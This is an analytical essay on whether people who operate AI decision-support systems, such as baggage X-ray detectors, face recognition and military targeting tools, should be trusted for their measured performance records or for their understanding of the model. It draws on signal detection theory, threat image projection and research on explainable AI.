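# Trusting the People Who Operate AI Decision-Support Systems: Performance Records or Understanding of the Model

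## Operators, their tools and the question of trust

A decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses, dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Many newer ones learn patterns from data instead. At an airport, a detector may mark the part of an X-ray image that could show a weapon. In a police control room, a face-recognition program proposes matches for a face on camera. In a military headquarters, software may suggest buildings or people as targets. The operator is the person who receives the output and decides what to do with it.

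Other people depend on the operator's decisions. A commander acts on the operator's report, a supervisor chooses who works the next shift, a court may have to weigh the operator's account, and the results affect the public. They can seldom repeat the work case by case, so they have to decide whether to trust the operator's judgement, and on what grounds. Some would look at how often the operator has been right when working with the system. Others would ask whether the operator understands the system well enough to know when it is wrong. The choice involves a trade-off, because the more accurate kinds of AI have often been harder to explain. An organisation that insists on explanation may give up some accuracy, while one that looks only at performance records may rely on people who cannot say why they were right.

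### Who trusts whom

Military use of AI requires trust from operators, commanders, political leaders and the public, according to *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds allies, who need confidence in one another's systems. These groups place their trust in different things. When a commander closes a terminal because an operator has accepted a detector's alarm, the commander is trusting the operator, who is trusting the machine.

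Most writing on trust and AI concerns the operator's trust in the machine. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, define it as the human's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can carry out its tasks. This definition does not include motive, and does not need to. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, identify a type of trust that depends only on judgements of predictability or reliability, and is therefore suitable for any artefact. They distinguish it from interpersonal trust, which, as *Principles into Practice* summarises it, involves understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions.

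Trust in an operator depends on belief in both their competence and their goodwill. Balis and O'Neill note that traditional definitions of trust assume a reasonable belief in both, and that most definitions also involve vulnerability, because trust requires the possibility of betrayal. They drop the goodwill requirement for machines, but it still applies to operators. A screener can wave bags through to shorten a queue, and an analyst can slant a report towards what the commander hopes to hear. A detector can be unreliable, but it has no such motives.

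One kind of trust can therefore be warranted without the other. A careful operator may get good results from a mediocre system by overriding it often, and a careless one may spoil the output of an excellent system. Each kind of trust can also influence the other. Balis and O'Neill use the term "transitive trust" for confidence in a technology that comes from confidence in a person connected with it. They give an example they heard from a retired French colonel. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment. The army then insisted that the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped to restore confidence. The jump showed that the supervisor sincerely believed in the machine, and it was also a small test of the machine. It gave the soldiers no evidence that the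 supervisor could spot a badly packed parachute, which is the skill they would need to trust in an operator. Trust can also pass from the machine to the person, when a good machine improves its operator's reputation.

McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that AI developers speak of making systems trustworthy, whereas legal discussion centres on whether responsible operators can reliably guide what a system does. The operator's conduct also matters after an accident. According to an article on AI mishaps in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, investigators would have to establish whether the AI was appropriate, whether people employed it correctly, and whether it behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the answers, the fault may lie with the operator, with the commander who chose the system, or with a design flaw that testing missed.

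### Detecting, ranking and recommending

Whether anyone can measure an operator's performance depends on the question the system helps to answer. When the question is whether a bag contains a weapon, somebody can usually find out the answer. An airport screener decides whether a bag is harmless or needs a secondary search, which typically combines a test for traces of explosive with a search by hand, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Within a few minutes, the search shows whether the screener was right to flag the bag.

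Even here the check is one-sided, because nobody opens the bags that the screener lets through. Many airports get round this with threat image projection (the subject of *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*), which uses software to add pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs to the X-ray images of real baggage. The airport knows which images contain these fictional threats, so it can count the ones a screener misses and give the screener feedback that would almost never come from real threats, because they are rare.

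Systems that rank people or recommend actions are harder to evaluate. Wood and colleagues separate intelligence processing, such as recognising a face or a tank, from the nomination of targets. Their main example of nomination is the Israel Defense Forces' Lavender system, known mostly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Lavender uses signs such as phone-call patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address to estimate how likely each person is to pose a threat, then ranks people by that score and flags the highest-scoring for possible lethal action. It is not obvious what later event would show such a score to be correct, because "poses a threat" is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what counts as a threat, and a strike removes most chances of checking the forecast.

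Balis and O'Neill make a similar distinction for military information in general. Staff can check a system's output about their own forces and, potentially, about where enemy forces are, but nobody can reliably determine what the enemy intends. This distinction only partly matches the one between detecting and recommending. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments in which people receive a prediction or recommendation and may follow or ignore it. One of the most common tasks in law was predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years. That forecast can eventually be checked, at least for defendants who go free. Recommendations about whom to strike or what an adversary is planning can seldom be checked even to that extent. A performance record, meaning scored results on cases whose true answer is known, is therefore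 easiest to build for detection and may not exist for much of targeting.

### Opacity and reliance

Many AI decision-support systems are opaque. People can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the system turns one into the other. A screener sees the X-ray image and the red box that the detector has drawn around a dark shape, but cannot follow the millions of calculations that produced the box. Balis and O'Neill attribute this opacity to the speed of such systems, the way their networks of algorithms interact, and the size and complexity of the data.

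The usual remedy is explainable AI (XAI), a set of methods that attach human-readable reasons to a model's output, such as a coloured patch over the part of the image that contributed most to the alarm. Balis and O'Neill are wary of it. They call an explanation "a story about a decision", and a compelling story need not be true. The coloured patch may cover the handle of a knife when the metal buckle beside it triggered the alarm. An operator who fluently repeats the system's explanation has therefore shown that they understand the explanation, but they may not understand the system.

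Operators can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should not. Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment in which 25 pilots in a simulated flight received an automated warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. All of them shut the engine down. Human-factors researchers call this an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong cue. The same pilots also made errors of omission, which means overlooking a problem because the machine has not alerted them. They missed incorrect information and other automation failures 55% of the time. More experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures, which weakens the case for trusting operators because of their years of service. However, the sample was small, and Konaev and colleagues caution that much of this research concerns older automation that follows fixed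 rules. They do not claim to know whether machine learning will make people more credulous or more suspicious.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject the machine's output when one should not. For example, a screener who once saw the detector mistake a hairdryer for a pistol might ignore its next twenty alarms. Konaev and colleagues report evidence that people prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better, and that people lose trust quickly when a system errs early. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the results of the two tendencies as "misuse", inappropriate reliance on automation, and "disuse", rejection of its capabilities.

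Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If the detector correctly marks a knife in one bag and wrongly marks an umbrella in the next, an operator who relies on it appropriately sends the first bag for a search and lets the second go. No operator manages this every time, and operators rarely have full knowledge of the system to guide them. According to the abstract of *Trust in automation*, trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding of the automation impractical. Similarly, a supervisor cannot fully know how an operator thinks and has to rely on incomplete evidence.

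### Anna and Ben

Suppose two operators, Anna and Ben, each examine the same 1,000 images using the same detector. Fifty of the images contain a threat, so the base rate, or the share of images that contain a real threat, is 5%. Anna flags 45 of the threats and 95 of the harmless images, but she cannot explain how the detector works. Ben flags 40 of the threats and 38 of the harmless images, and he can describe the detector's typical errors, such as missing blades seen edge-on and raising false alarms over dense electronics.

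Two rates describe each one's past performance. The hit rate is the share of real threats flagged, which is 45 out of 50 for Anna. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, which is 95 out of 950 for her.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 4% |
| Share of all images judged correctly | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Share of flagged images that held a threat | 32% | 51% |
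| Sensitivity, d' | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Criterion, c | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Anna looks better on the first line and Ben on the next three. The share of correct judgements is a particularly poor guide, because an operator who flagged nothing would score 95%, well above Anna. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that all such figures mix an operator's ability to tell threats from harmless cases with the operator's general readiness to say "threat". Radiologists had the same problem in the 1940s, when they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some of them called an image positive more readily than others did.

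Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each image as giving the operator some amount of evidence for a threat. Harmless images give little on average and threats give more, but the amounts vary and the two distributions overlap, so that an innocent radio can look worse than a well-hidden knife. The operator flags every image whose evidence exceeds a certain level, the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more threats and also raises more false alarms. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

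d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below that point. Anna's sensitivity is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and Ben's is 0.84 − (−1.75) = 2.59. A sensitivity of zero would mean an operator could not tell threats from harmless images.

On this measure Anna and Ben discriminate almost equally well, but their criteria differ. The measure c gives the criterion's distance from the neutral point, where the two curves cross, and a positive value means a leaning towards "no threat". Anna's criterion is at the neutral point, while Ben needs more evidence before he raises an alarm. If he adopted Anna's criterion, he would get roughly her results, about 90% hits and 10% false alarms. Which criterion is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Anna finds five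 more threats than Ben but causes 57 more needless searches, which may be worthwhile when the threats are bombs but not when they are penknives.

The near-tie rests on an assumption, namely that both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide. For baggage X-rays the assumption appears to be false. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to inspect images once in their normal way and once with a greater readiness to flag. Their d' fell under the second instruction, although a valid measure of ability should have stayed put. In a further experiment with 124 screeners, confidence ratings pointed to a wider spread of evidence for threats than for harmless bags. One possible reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others. Sterchi and colleagues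 recommend reporting a corrected measure alongside d':

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the harmless distribution divided by the width of the threat distribution, and they estimate it at 0.5 for this work. With that value, Anna scores 2.43 and Ben 2.17, so she has a modest lead if the images are of baggage. But the test included only 50 threats, so chance could account for the whole gap between their hit rates.

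The figures also may not measure the operator's own ability, because they score a person and a detector working together. If the detector alone would have flagged the same 140 images as Anna, then she added nothing, and a supervisor impressed by her record would really be trusting the detector. The supervisor cannot rule this out from her totals and would need to compare her decisions with the detector's output image by image. Ben's account of the detector's errors suggests that he does more than pass on its alarms. But an operator can describe an error accurately and still miss it when it occurs, and Ben's totals do not show that his knowledge helped.

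A supervisor who can put only one of them on the next shift must decide whether Anna's scores or Ben's understanding is the better reason for trust. One basis for trust is measured performance, whether or not the operator can explain the system. Another is explanatory understanding, the ability to say why the model gives an output and when it is likely to be wrong. A third is familiarity, a feel for how one particular system behaves that comes from long use and is often hard to put into words. Nathan Wood calls this kind of operator a "handler", paired with an opaque system much as a dog handler is with a dog. Anna might have this familiarity even though she cannot say how the detector works.

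## The case for trusting measured performance

People who would base trust on the performance record start from the fact that an outsider can often verify results without being able to follow the reasoning behind them. The supervisor choosing between Anna and Ben may know less about X-ray images than either of them, and may be unable to check whether Ben's account of the detector's errors is correct, but can still count the threats that each of them found.

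### How an outsider can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. By an expert he means someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can use it to answer new questions correctly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) criticises the way philosophers have framed this problem, but accepts that a novice has little hope of settling the disputed issue directly, because training gives experts a significant edge. The novice has to assess the experts instead. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help:

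- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences
- signs of interests or biases that might distort an expert's opinion
- the experts' past track records

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot check many of the premises. The novice can still watch how the experts argue, and an expert who answers every objection while the rival answers none probably knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. Ben's description of the detector's errors could also be coached, which is a risk for a supervisor who cannot test it.

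Agreement between experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing to his word. In terms of probability, if X already believes a claim, Y's agreement supports it further only when

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

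The same condition applies to an operator who reviews a detector's alarms. Suppose 5% of bags contain a threat, and the detector marks 90% of the threats and 10% of the harmless bags. A marked bag then has a 32% chance of containing a threat. If the operator confirms 80% of the correct alarms and 80% of the false ones, the chance after her confirmation is still 32%. If she confirms 95% of the correct alarms and only half of the false ones, it rises to 47%. Her supervisor can measure these confirmation rates by scoring her decisions on bags whose contents are known.

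Anyone who relies on credentials must still judge whether to trust whoever awarded them. Goldman cites a critique of the mental health professions that describes high levels of certification alongside doubtful expertise. Evidence of bias can be a strong reason to distrust someone, but an unbiased person may still be incompetent. In one study Goldman describes, 38% of cancer-drug reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

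Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot judge an expert's answers now might seem equally unable to have judged the earlier ones. He answers that a question can be beyond a novice at one time and easy at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Someone who has no idea why an air conditioner failed can see that it works again after a technician repairs it. At an airport, a screener's claim that a bag contains a knife becomes easy to check once a colleague opens the bag.

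A good record also has to be hard to achieve by luck. Goldman points out that a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to find the right one by guessing. A screener's question has only two answers, so a single correct alarm proves little and the supervisor needs many scored cases. Records are not always available. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often the expert witnesses have been right. Goldman suggests that people can then extend trust from a few experts with verified records to those they have trained or vouched for. An airport could trust a new screener on this basis until he has scores of his own.

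### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

Goldman is also the main proponent of process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes his comparison with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. The drinker does not have to know how the machine works.

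Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations, which involve so many steps that no human could gain access to them all and check them. If justification required checking every step, scientists would never be justified in believing a simulation's results. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Since nobody can establish reliability by inspecting the steps, the evidence for it has to come from outside the simulation. They name four sources:

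- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the real world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation a stronger one. An operator's performance record most resembles validation, because both compare outputs with independently established facts.

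Durán and Formanek also ask for more than standard reliabilism, which requires only that the process be reliable. They want researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods that show its reliability. How far an operator's score justifies trust therefore depends on how good the test was. A 95% hit rate on pistols that any beginner could spot is a poor reason to trust a screener to find well-hidden explosives.

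*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the view that justification requires seeing inside them. It describes a case in which transparency would justify the belief that a suspect is a criminal, even though the algorithm would be unreliable by the standards of computational reliabilism. If that is right, a person who understands how an algorithm reached its output can still trust that output too much.

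London (2018), in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. He also argues that the lack of explanation in some medical AI is nothing new in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

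He concludes that, where people know little about the underlying causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk, unless it brings some other benefit that makes up for the loss. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and compare people and machines on the same tasks. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* objects that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. This is a good point about adoption, since an accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it, but it does not show that doctors make better decisions with a system they understand.

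### From experts and models to operators

Goldman writes about experts, Durán and Formanek about simulations and London about medical AI, so none of these arguments is directly about operators. To apply them to Anna, we have to treat her and her detector as a single process that takes in an image and produces a decision. This makes some sense because human judgement is often opaque too. Equally qualified doctors can reach different conclusions from the same data without being able to say exactly how they weighed it.

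In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that a third party, such as a patient, manager or regulator, is justified in accepting the joint output of a person and an AI system if a reliable interaction between them produced it. But they assess the interaction as a general process in which the task, AI system and way of working are fixed and the qualified person can vary. Their argument therefore supports trust in "a trained screener using this detector" but gives no reason to trust Anna in particular.

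Anna needs her own scores only if operators differ enough for the average to be a poor guide to any one of them. In that case, the process to assess is "Anna using this detector on cabin bags". Even that category can be too broad. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that comparisons of reliability can differ between a whole population, a local community and patients with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level. Anna might be better than Ben at finding guns but worse at finding knives, so her supervisor has to decide which comparison fits the shift.

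A joint score also leaves open how much the operator contributed. Ferrario and colleagues use the term "complementarity" for cases in which the pair makes fewer or less serious errors than either would alone:

error of the pair < the smaller of (error of the person alone, error of the AI alone)

Anna and her detector were wrong on 10% of the 1,000 images. That would be complementarity if Anna alone would have been wrong on 15% and the detector alone on 12%, but not if the detector alone would have been wrong on 8%. To find out, the airport would have to record what each would have decided alone, which takes more work than scoring the final decisions. It would be unwise to assume complementarity, because Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone, and did worse on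 prediction tasks.

They treat complementarity as strong evidence of reliability but do not require it. If the detector never made a mistake, an operator who simply accepted its output would be reliable while adding nothing. Two poor performers can also achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor. They also want evidence besides past accuracy, such as training in how the system fails and procedures for telling users about updates.

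A record from ordinary shifts also gives some evidence of goodwill, because even a capable screener will miss threats if they pass bags without checking them. It offers much less protection against a screener who performs well every day and then lets an accomplice's bag through once.

### Threat image projection

Airports use this approach in threat image projection, which mixes fictional threats into a screener's ordinary work and gives the screener limited time to respond to each one. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain that a message confirms the detection if the screener flags the fictional threat, and reports a miss if time runs out. If the screener flags a bag with no projected image, the message says so, and staff still have to find out whether the bag contains a real threat.

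The system saves each result, so every screener builds up a personal hit rate over weeks and months. The projected images do not give a false-alarm rate, because an alarm on a bag without a projected image may be a mistake or a real find, and someone has to search the bag to find out. Since a screener could get a perfect hit rate by flagging every bag, a supervisor also needs the results of bag searches.

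Hofer and Schwaninger ran two studies of whether these data are good enough to assess individuals. They recommended using aggregated results, since a handful of projections is a weak basis for judging anyone. The projections also affect the performance they measure. When threats are very rare, screeners become less inclined to flag anything and miss more of them. The fictional threats make targets more frequent, so some of the system's value may come from countering this effect and from regular feedback, rather than from helping supervisors decide whom to trust.

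The same data can help determine how long an operator should work without a break. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. Longer periods would be more practical for many airports. Scores by time on task would show whether longer periods are safe, without requiring a theory of attention.

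If a screener keeps missing knives, a supervisor can assign practice with knives, and some training software adjusts its difficulty to each person's progress. Airports also use separate image tests. CASRA (2019), a Zurich organisation that sells one, advertises it for certification and for finding individual weaknesses. According to CASRA, EU rules require regular evaluation of all X-ray screeners. The EU regulation, which the European Commission amended in 2025, requires screeners to renew their certification at least every three years, and those who do not pass lose their authorisation to operate the equipment. In the United States, federal law requires an annual proficiency review, and screeners need a satisfactory performance record to keep their jobs. In both systems, a person who can explain X-ray imaging perfectly but keeps missing weapons should eventually stop screening bags.

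### Evidence before reliance

Threat image projection scores people who are already on duty. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) calls for evidence before an algorithm is put into use. Many governments allow the use of an algorithm provided that a person oversees it. Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight required. The requirement can then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. He proposes that a government agency be required to justify using the algorithm and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before the agency could use the algorithm.

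Under an ordinary oversight policy, officials can assume that a trained operator will catch the algorithm's mistakes until an accident suggests otherwise. Green's proposal would require them to test that assumption first, for instance by giving operators cases in which the algorithm is sometimes wrong and counting how many errors they correct. These results would describe the arrangement as a whole, so they could show that most operators catch errors even if a particular operator does not. An agency that wanted to trust particular people would still need individual scores afterwards.

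### Records look backward

A performance record describes past cases, and the conditions that produced it may change. Hatherley discusses two ways this happens with machine learning. The first is dataset shift, in which the data a system receives in use come to differ from the data it learned from, and its performance falls. This can happen when a hospital changes its record-keeping software or begins to serve a different population. The second is updating the system, which developers often do in response to dataset shift. An update can change the system's behaviour in ways that users do not expect. A doctor may enter the same information about two similar patients, one before the update and one after, and receive different diagnoses. The same can happen to a doctor who moves between hospitals that update their copies separately.

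Operators learn through repeated use when to rely on a system, and an update can invalidate what they have learned. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the joint accuracy of people and AI systems, though accuracy eventually recovered as users adjusted. An improvement to Anna's detector could therefore make her decisions worse for a time. Her excellent record would still be accurate, but it would describe her work with the old version.

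Defenders of performance records can reply that testing can continue. Threat image projection keeps producing results, so a supervisor can compare an operator's scores before and after each update. Ferrario and colleagues include continued performance tracking, version records and notice of changes among the practices that support reliability over time. An airport could also have screeners practise with the new version on stored images, and return them to live bags only when their scores have recovered.

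The reply works best where tests are frequent and resemble the current work. Even then, a drop in performance becomes visible only after the operator has made some mistakes, and some of those may involve real bags. The stored images can also fall out of date, because the library cannot include weapon designs that nobody has yet seen. And continuous testing needs a steady supply of cases with known answers, which is much harder to arrange for judgements about an enemy's intentions than for baggage.

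## The case for trusting operators who can explain the model

Continued testing helps little when a case is unlike any the operator has been scored on, or when nobody will ever learn the right answer. People who would base trust on understanding start from such cases, hoping that an operator who knows why the system behaves as it does can judge situations no test has covered. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the operator knows.

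### Three things an operator may know

Ben can describe the detector's typical errors, which means he knows what it is good and bad at. He might also know why it marked a particular bag, perhaps because of a metal buckle, and how its network turns pixels into an alarm.

An operator can have any of these without the others. The engineer who built the network may never have seen it fail on real baggage. Ben may have learned his list of the detector's errors on a course but be unable to explain any particular alarm. Even if someone explains one alarm to him, he may not know how the detector will treat the next bag.

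Writers often ask for one kind of knowledge and then defend another. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, begins with demands for insight into the "inner workings" of military AI, but her solution is explainable AI that gives reasons for particular decisions. She compares the operator to a driver wondering whether to override a navigation system. That driver needs to know why the system suggests this road, not how it calculates routes. Shackelford and Lilly (2026), in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, call for "commanders who understand their tools", which could mean any of the three kinds of knowledge.

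When a model is simple, the difference between knowing how it works, why it made a given prediction and what it ignores hardly matters. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from three rules about age and past crimes. Anyone who reads the rules knows all three things. With a large neural network, an argument for one kind of knowledge no longer supports the other two.

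### Cases unlike the record

A system with an excellent record can fail badly when conditions change. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images taken in two plain settings, sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in other images from those settings, but only 22.8% in images from factory, urban and woodland scenes, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing.

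A supervisor who had seen only the first figure would expect both the network and an operator who followed it to do well in a city. An operator who knew that the training images came from open ground would have reason to doubt this before the network made its first mistake.

Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. An operator who knows which angles the training images cover can therefore estimate how far to trust a match at a new angle. Other limits are harder to guess. Adding training images at the test angle for most vehicle types made the system worse at recognising the rest. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the types without such images was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had them. The network misclassified most of these vehicles as types that did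 have them.

This preprint, by a single author, tested networks without operators. It shows that the networks have limits worth knowing, but not that operators who know them make better decisions. Those limits were also found by scoring the networks on thousands of images, not by explaining individual outputs. The case for understanding therefore depends on test results too, though these cover the system under many conditions rather than one operator's performance. The operator contributes by recognising when a case resembles the conditions in which the system did badly.

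### Right answers from the wrong cue

A correct answer improves a performance record no matter how the model reached it. Shaya also used an older set of radar images showing ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle is, then trained and tested a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

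This shows only that the background can reveal the answer. Evidence that networks use it comes from an earlier study by Belloni and colleagues, cited by Shaya, in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) likewise warns that a recognition rate above 99% does not mean a network has solved the problem correctly. The background can also lower accuracy when the scene changes. In Shaya's change-of-scene test, a network given only the vehicle scored 30.8%, eight points more than one given the whole image.

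Networks with identical scores can rely on such a cue to different degrees. Two of Shaya's networks each scored 99.1% on complete images of the military vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out, one scored 79.2% and the other 73.3%. A supervisor comparing their ordinary records would have had no reason to prefer either network, or either of two operators who accepted the networks' outputs without question.

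An operator who receives explanations may still miss the wrong cue. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*) found that none of the explanation methods they tested helped people detect a false cue they had not been told about. Shaya exposed the problem by removing parts of the images, which is a job for the people who test a system. They can then warn operators to be suspicious of matches on unfamiliar ground.

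### Decisions that others can question

An operator who gives reasons also lets other people check them. Kovite describes the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. The intended target was a similar building nearby that the Taliban occupied. Before the strike, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. This reply assumed what the aircrew member had questioned. Nobody caught the mistake in time, but someone could have caught it from the reply, whereas a good hit rate would have given the aircrew no reasoning to examine.

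Rudin gives a legal example. COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts, predicts whether a person will be arrested after release. It does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who does know can correct for the gap, and a defence lawyer can ask whether the judge has done so. COMPAS also uses more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a form is

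1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Someone who can see how the score depends on each entry is more likely to find an error that changed it. This argument would hold even if operators who understood the model were no more accurate than others and there were no legal duty to give reasons.

However, it matters whether the reasons are the real ones. Kovite reviews evidence that people explain their own choices poorly. In one experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to say Tide when asked to name a laundry detergent. None of them mentioned the word pair when asked why, and some said they liked the box. Kovite also discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to escalate a false warning of an American nuclear attack. He said that five missiles were too few for a real attack, that the warning system was new, and that ground radar had not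 confirmed the launch. He also mentioned a gut feeling, which Kovite thinks probably drove the decision. Other people can assess Petrov's reasons on their merits even if he thought of them afterwards. But reasons he thought of afterwards are weak evidence of how he would decide next time, which is what someone trusting an operator needs to know.

### Plans that nobody can check in advance

Understanding might seem most necessary where no performance record is possible. In *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a good enough standard for classifiers that identify things such as enemy vehicles. Operators may be uncertain at the time, but they can in principle verify the identification, and the model can be retrained if it was wrong. But with generative systems that draft plans or predict what an enemy intends, nobody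 can know in advance whether the output is right, and people may still disagree about it afterwards. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data, so counting successes and failures is a poor way to assess anyone's judgement.

Pfaff also accepts reliability as a standard for summaries, which generative systems often write, so his distinction is really between outputs that people can check and those they cannot. He may be too generous to classifiers. An identification may be verifiable in principle, but a crew cannot check it if they must act before anyone has seen the vehicle, on ground where accuracy has fallen from 97% to 23%.

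Pfaff's remedy is for commanders to assess the "fit" between their surroundings and the whole arrangement of people, software and data, rather than to rely on an operator who can explain the model. They would ask whether the arrangement presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations of events and improves with feedback. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) gives the example of software that flags an unusual spacing between enemy armoured vehicles. Soldiers suppose that the vehicles may be a feint or may be guarding something valuable, such as air defences, and then look for electronic signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. For a planner, testing the output against other evidence in this way, without asking how the model produced it, may be a more useful skill than explaining the model.

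Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect the most inventive AI plans to be the hardest for commanders to understand. They share Balis and O'Neill's worry that a compelling explanation may be untrue, and add that nobody would have time to check it in battle. They propose having several independently developed AIs work on the same problem and passing a plan to the commander only if their answers agree, much as artillery crews compare independent calculations before firing. A human would investigate any disagreement. But AIs trained on similar data could make the same mistake, and their agreement would then add as little evidence as agreement among the guru's followers. An article in *Military Strategy Magazine* expresses doubt that language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning at all. Pfaff's argument therefore weakens the case for relying on records in planning,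 but does not show that explanatory understanding can replace them.

### Explanations in combat

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, agrees that explanations help engineers design a system and find out why it went wrong. He doubts they are much help to the people who use it in combat. A short explanation will probably leave out subtle factors behind the output, including some the system tends to get wrong. A full one would take too long to read, and understanding it might require training in computer science. Explanations given before a mission would also be incomplete, because nobody can list every angle, temperature and lighting condition the system might encounter.

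Wood uses an example from Rudin to show how misleading an explanation can be. In it, a picture of a dog appears with two heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of the picture a network used as evidence. One heatmap shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence for a transverse flute, but they look almost the same. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not how the network used it. An operator who saw only the husky map might find it convincing, and Rudin complains that researchers often show only the map for the correct answer.

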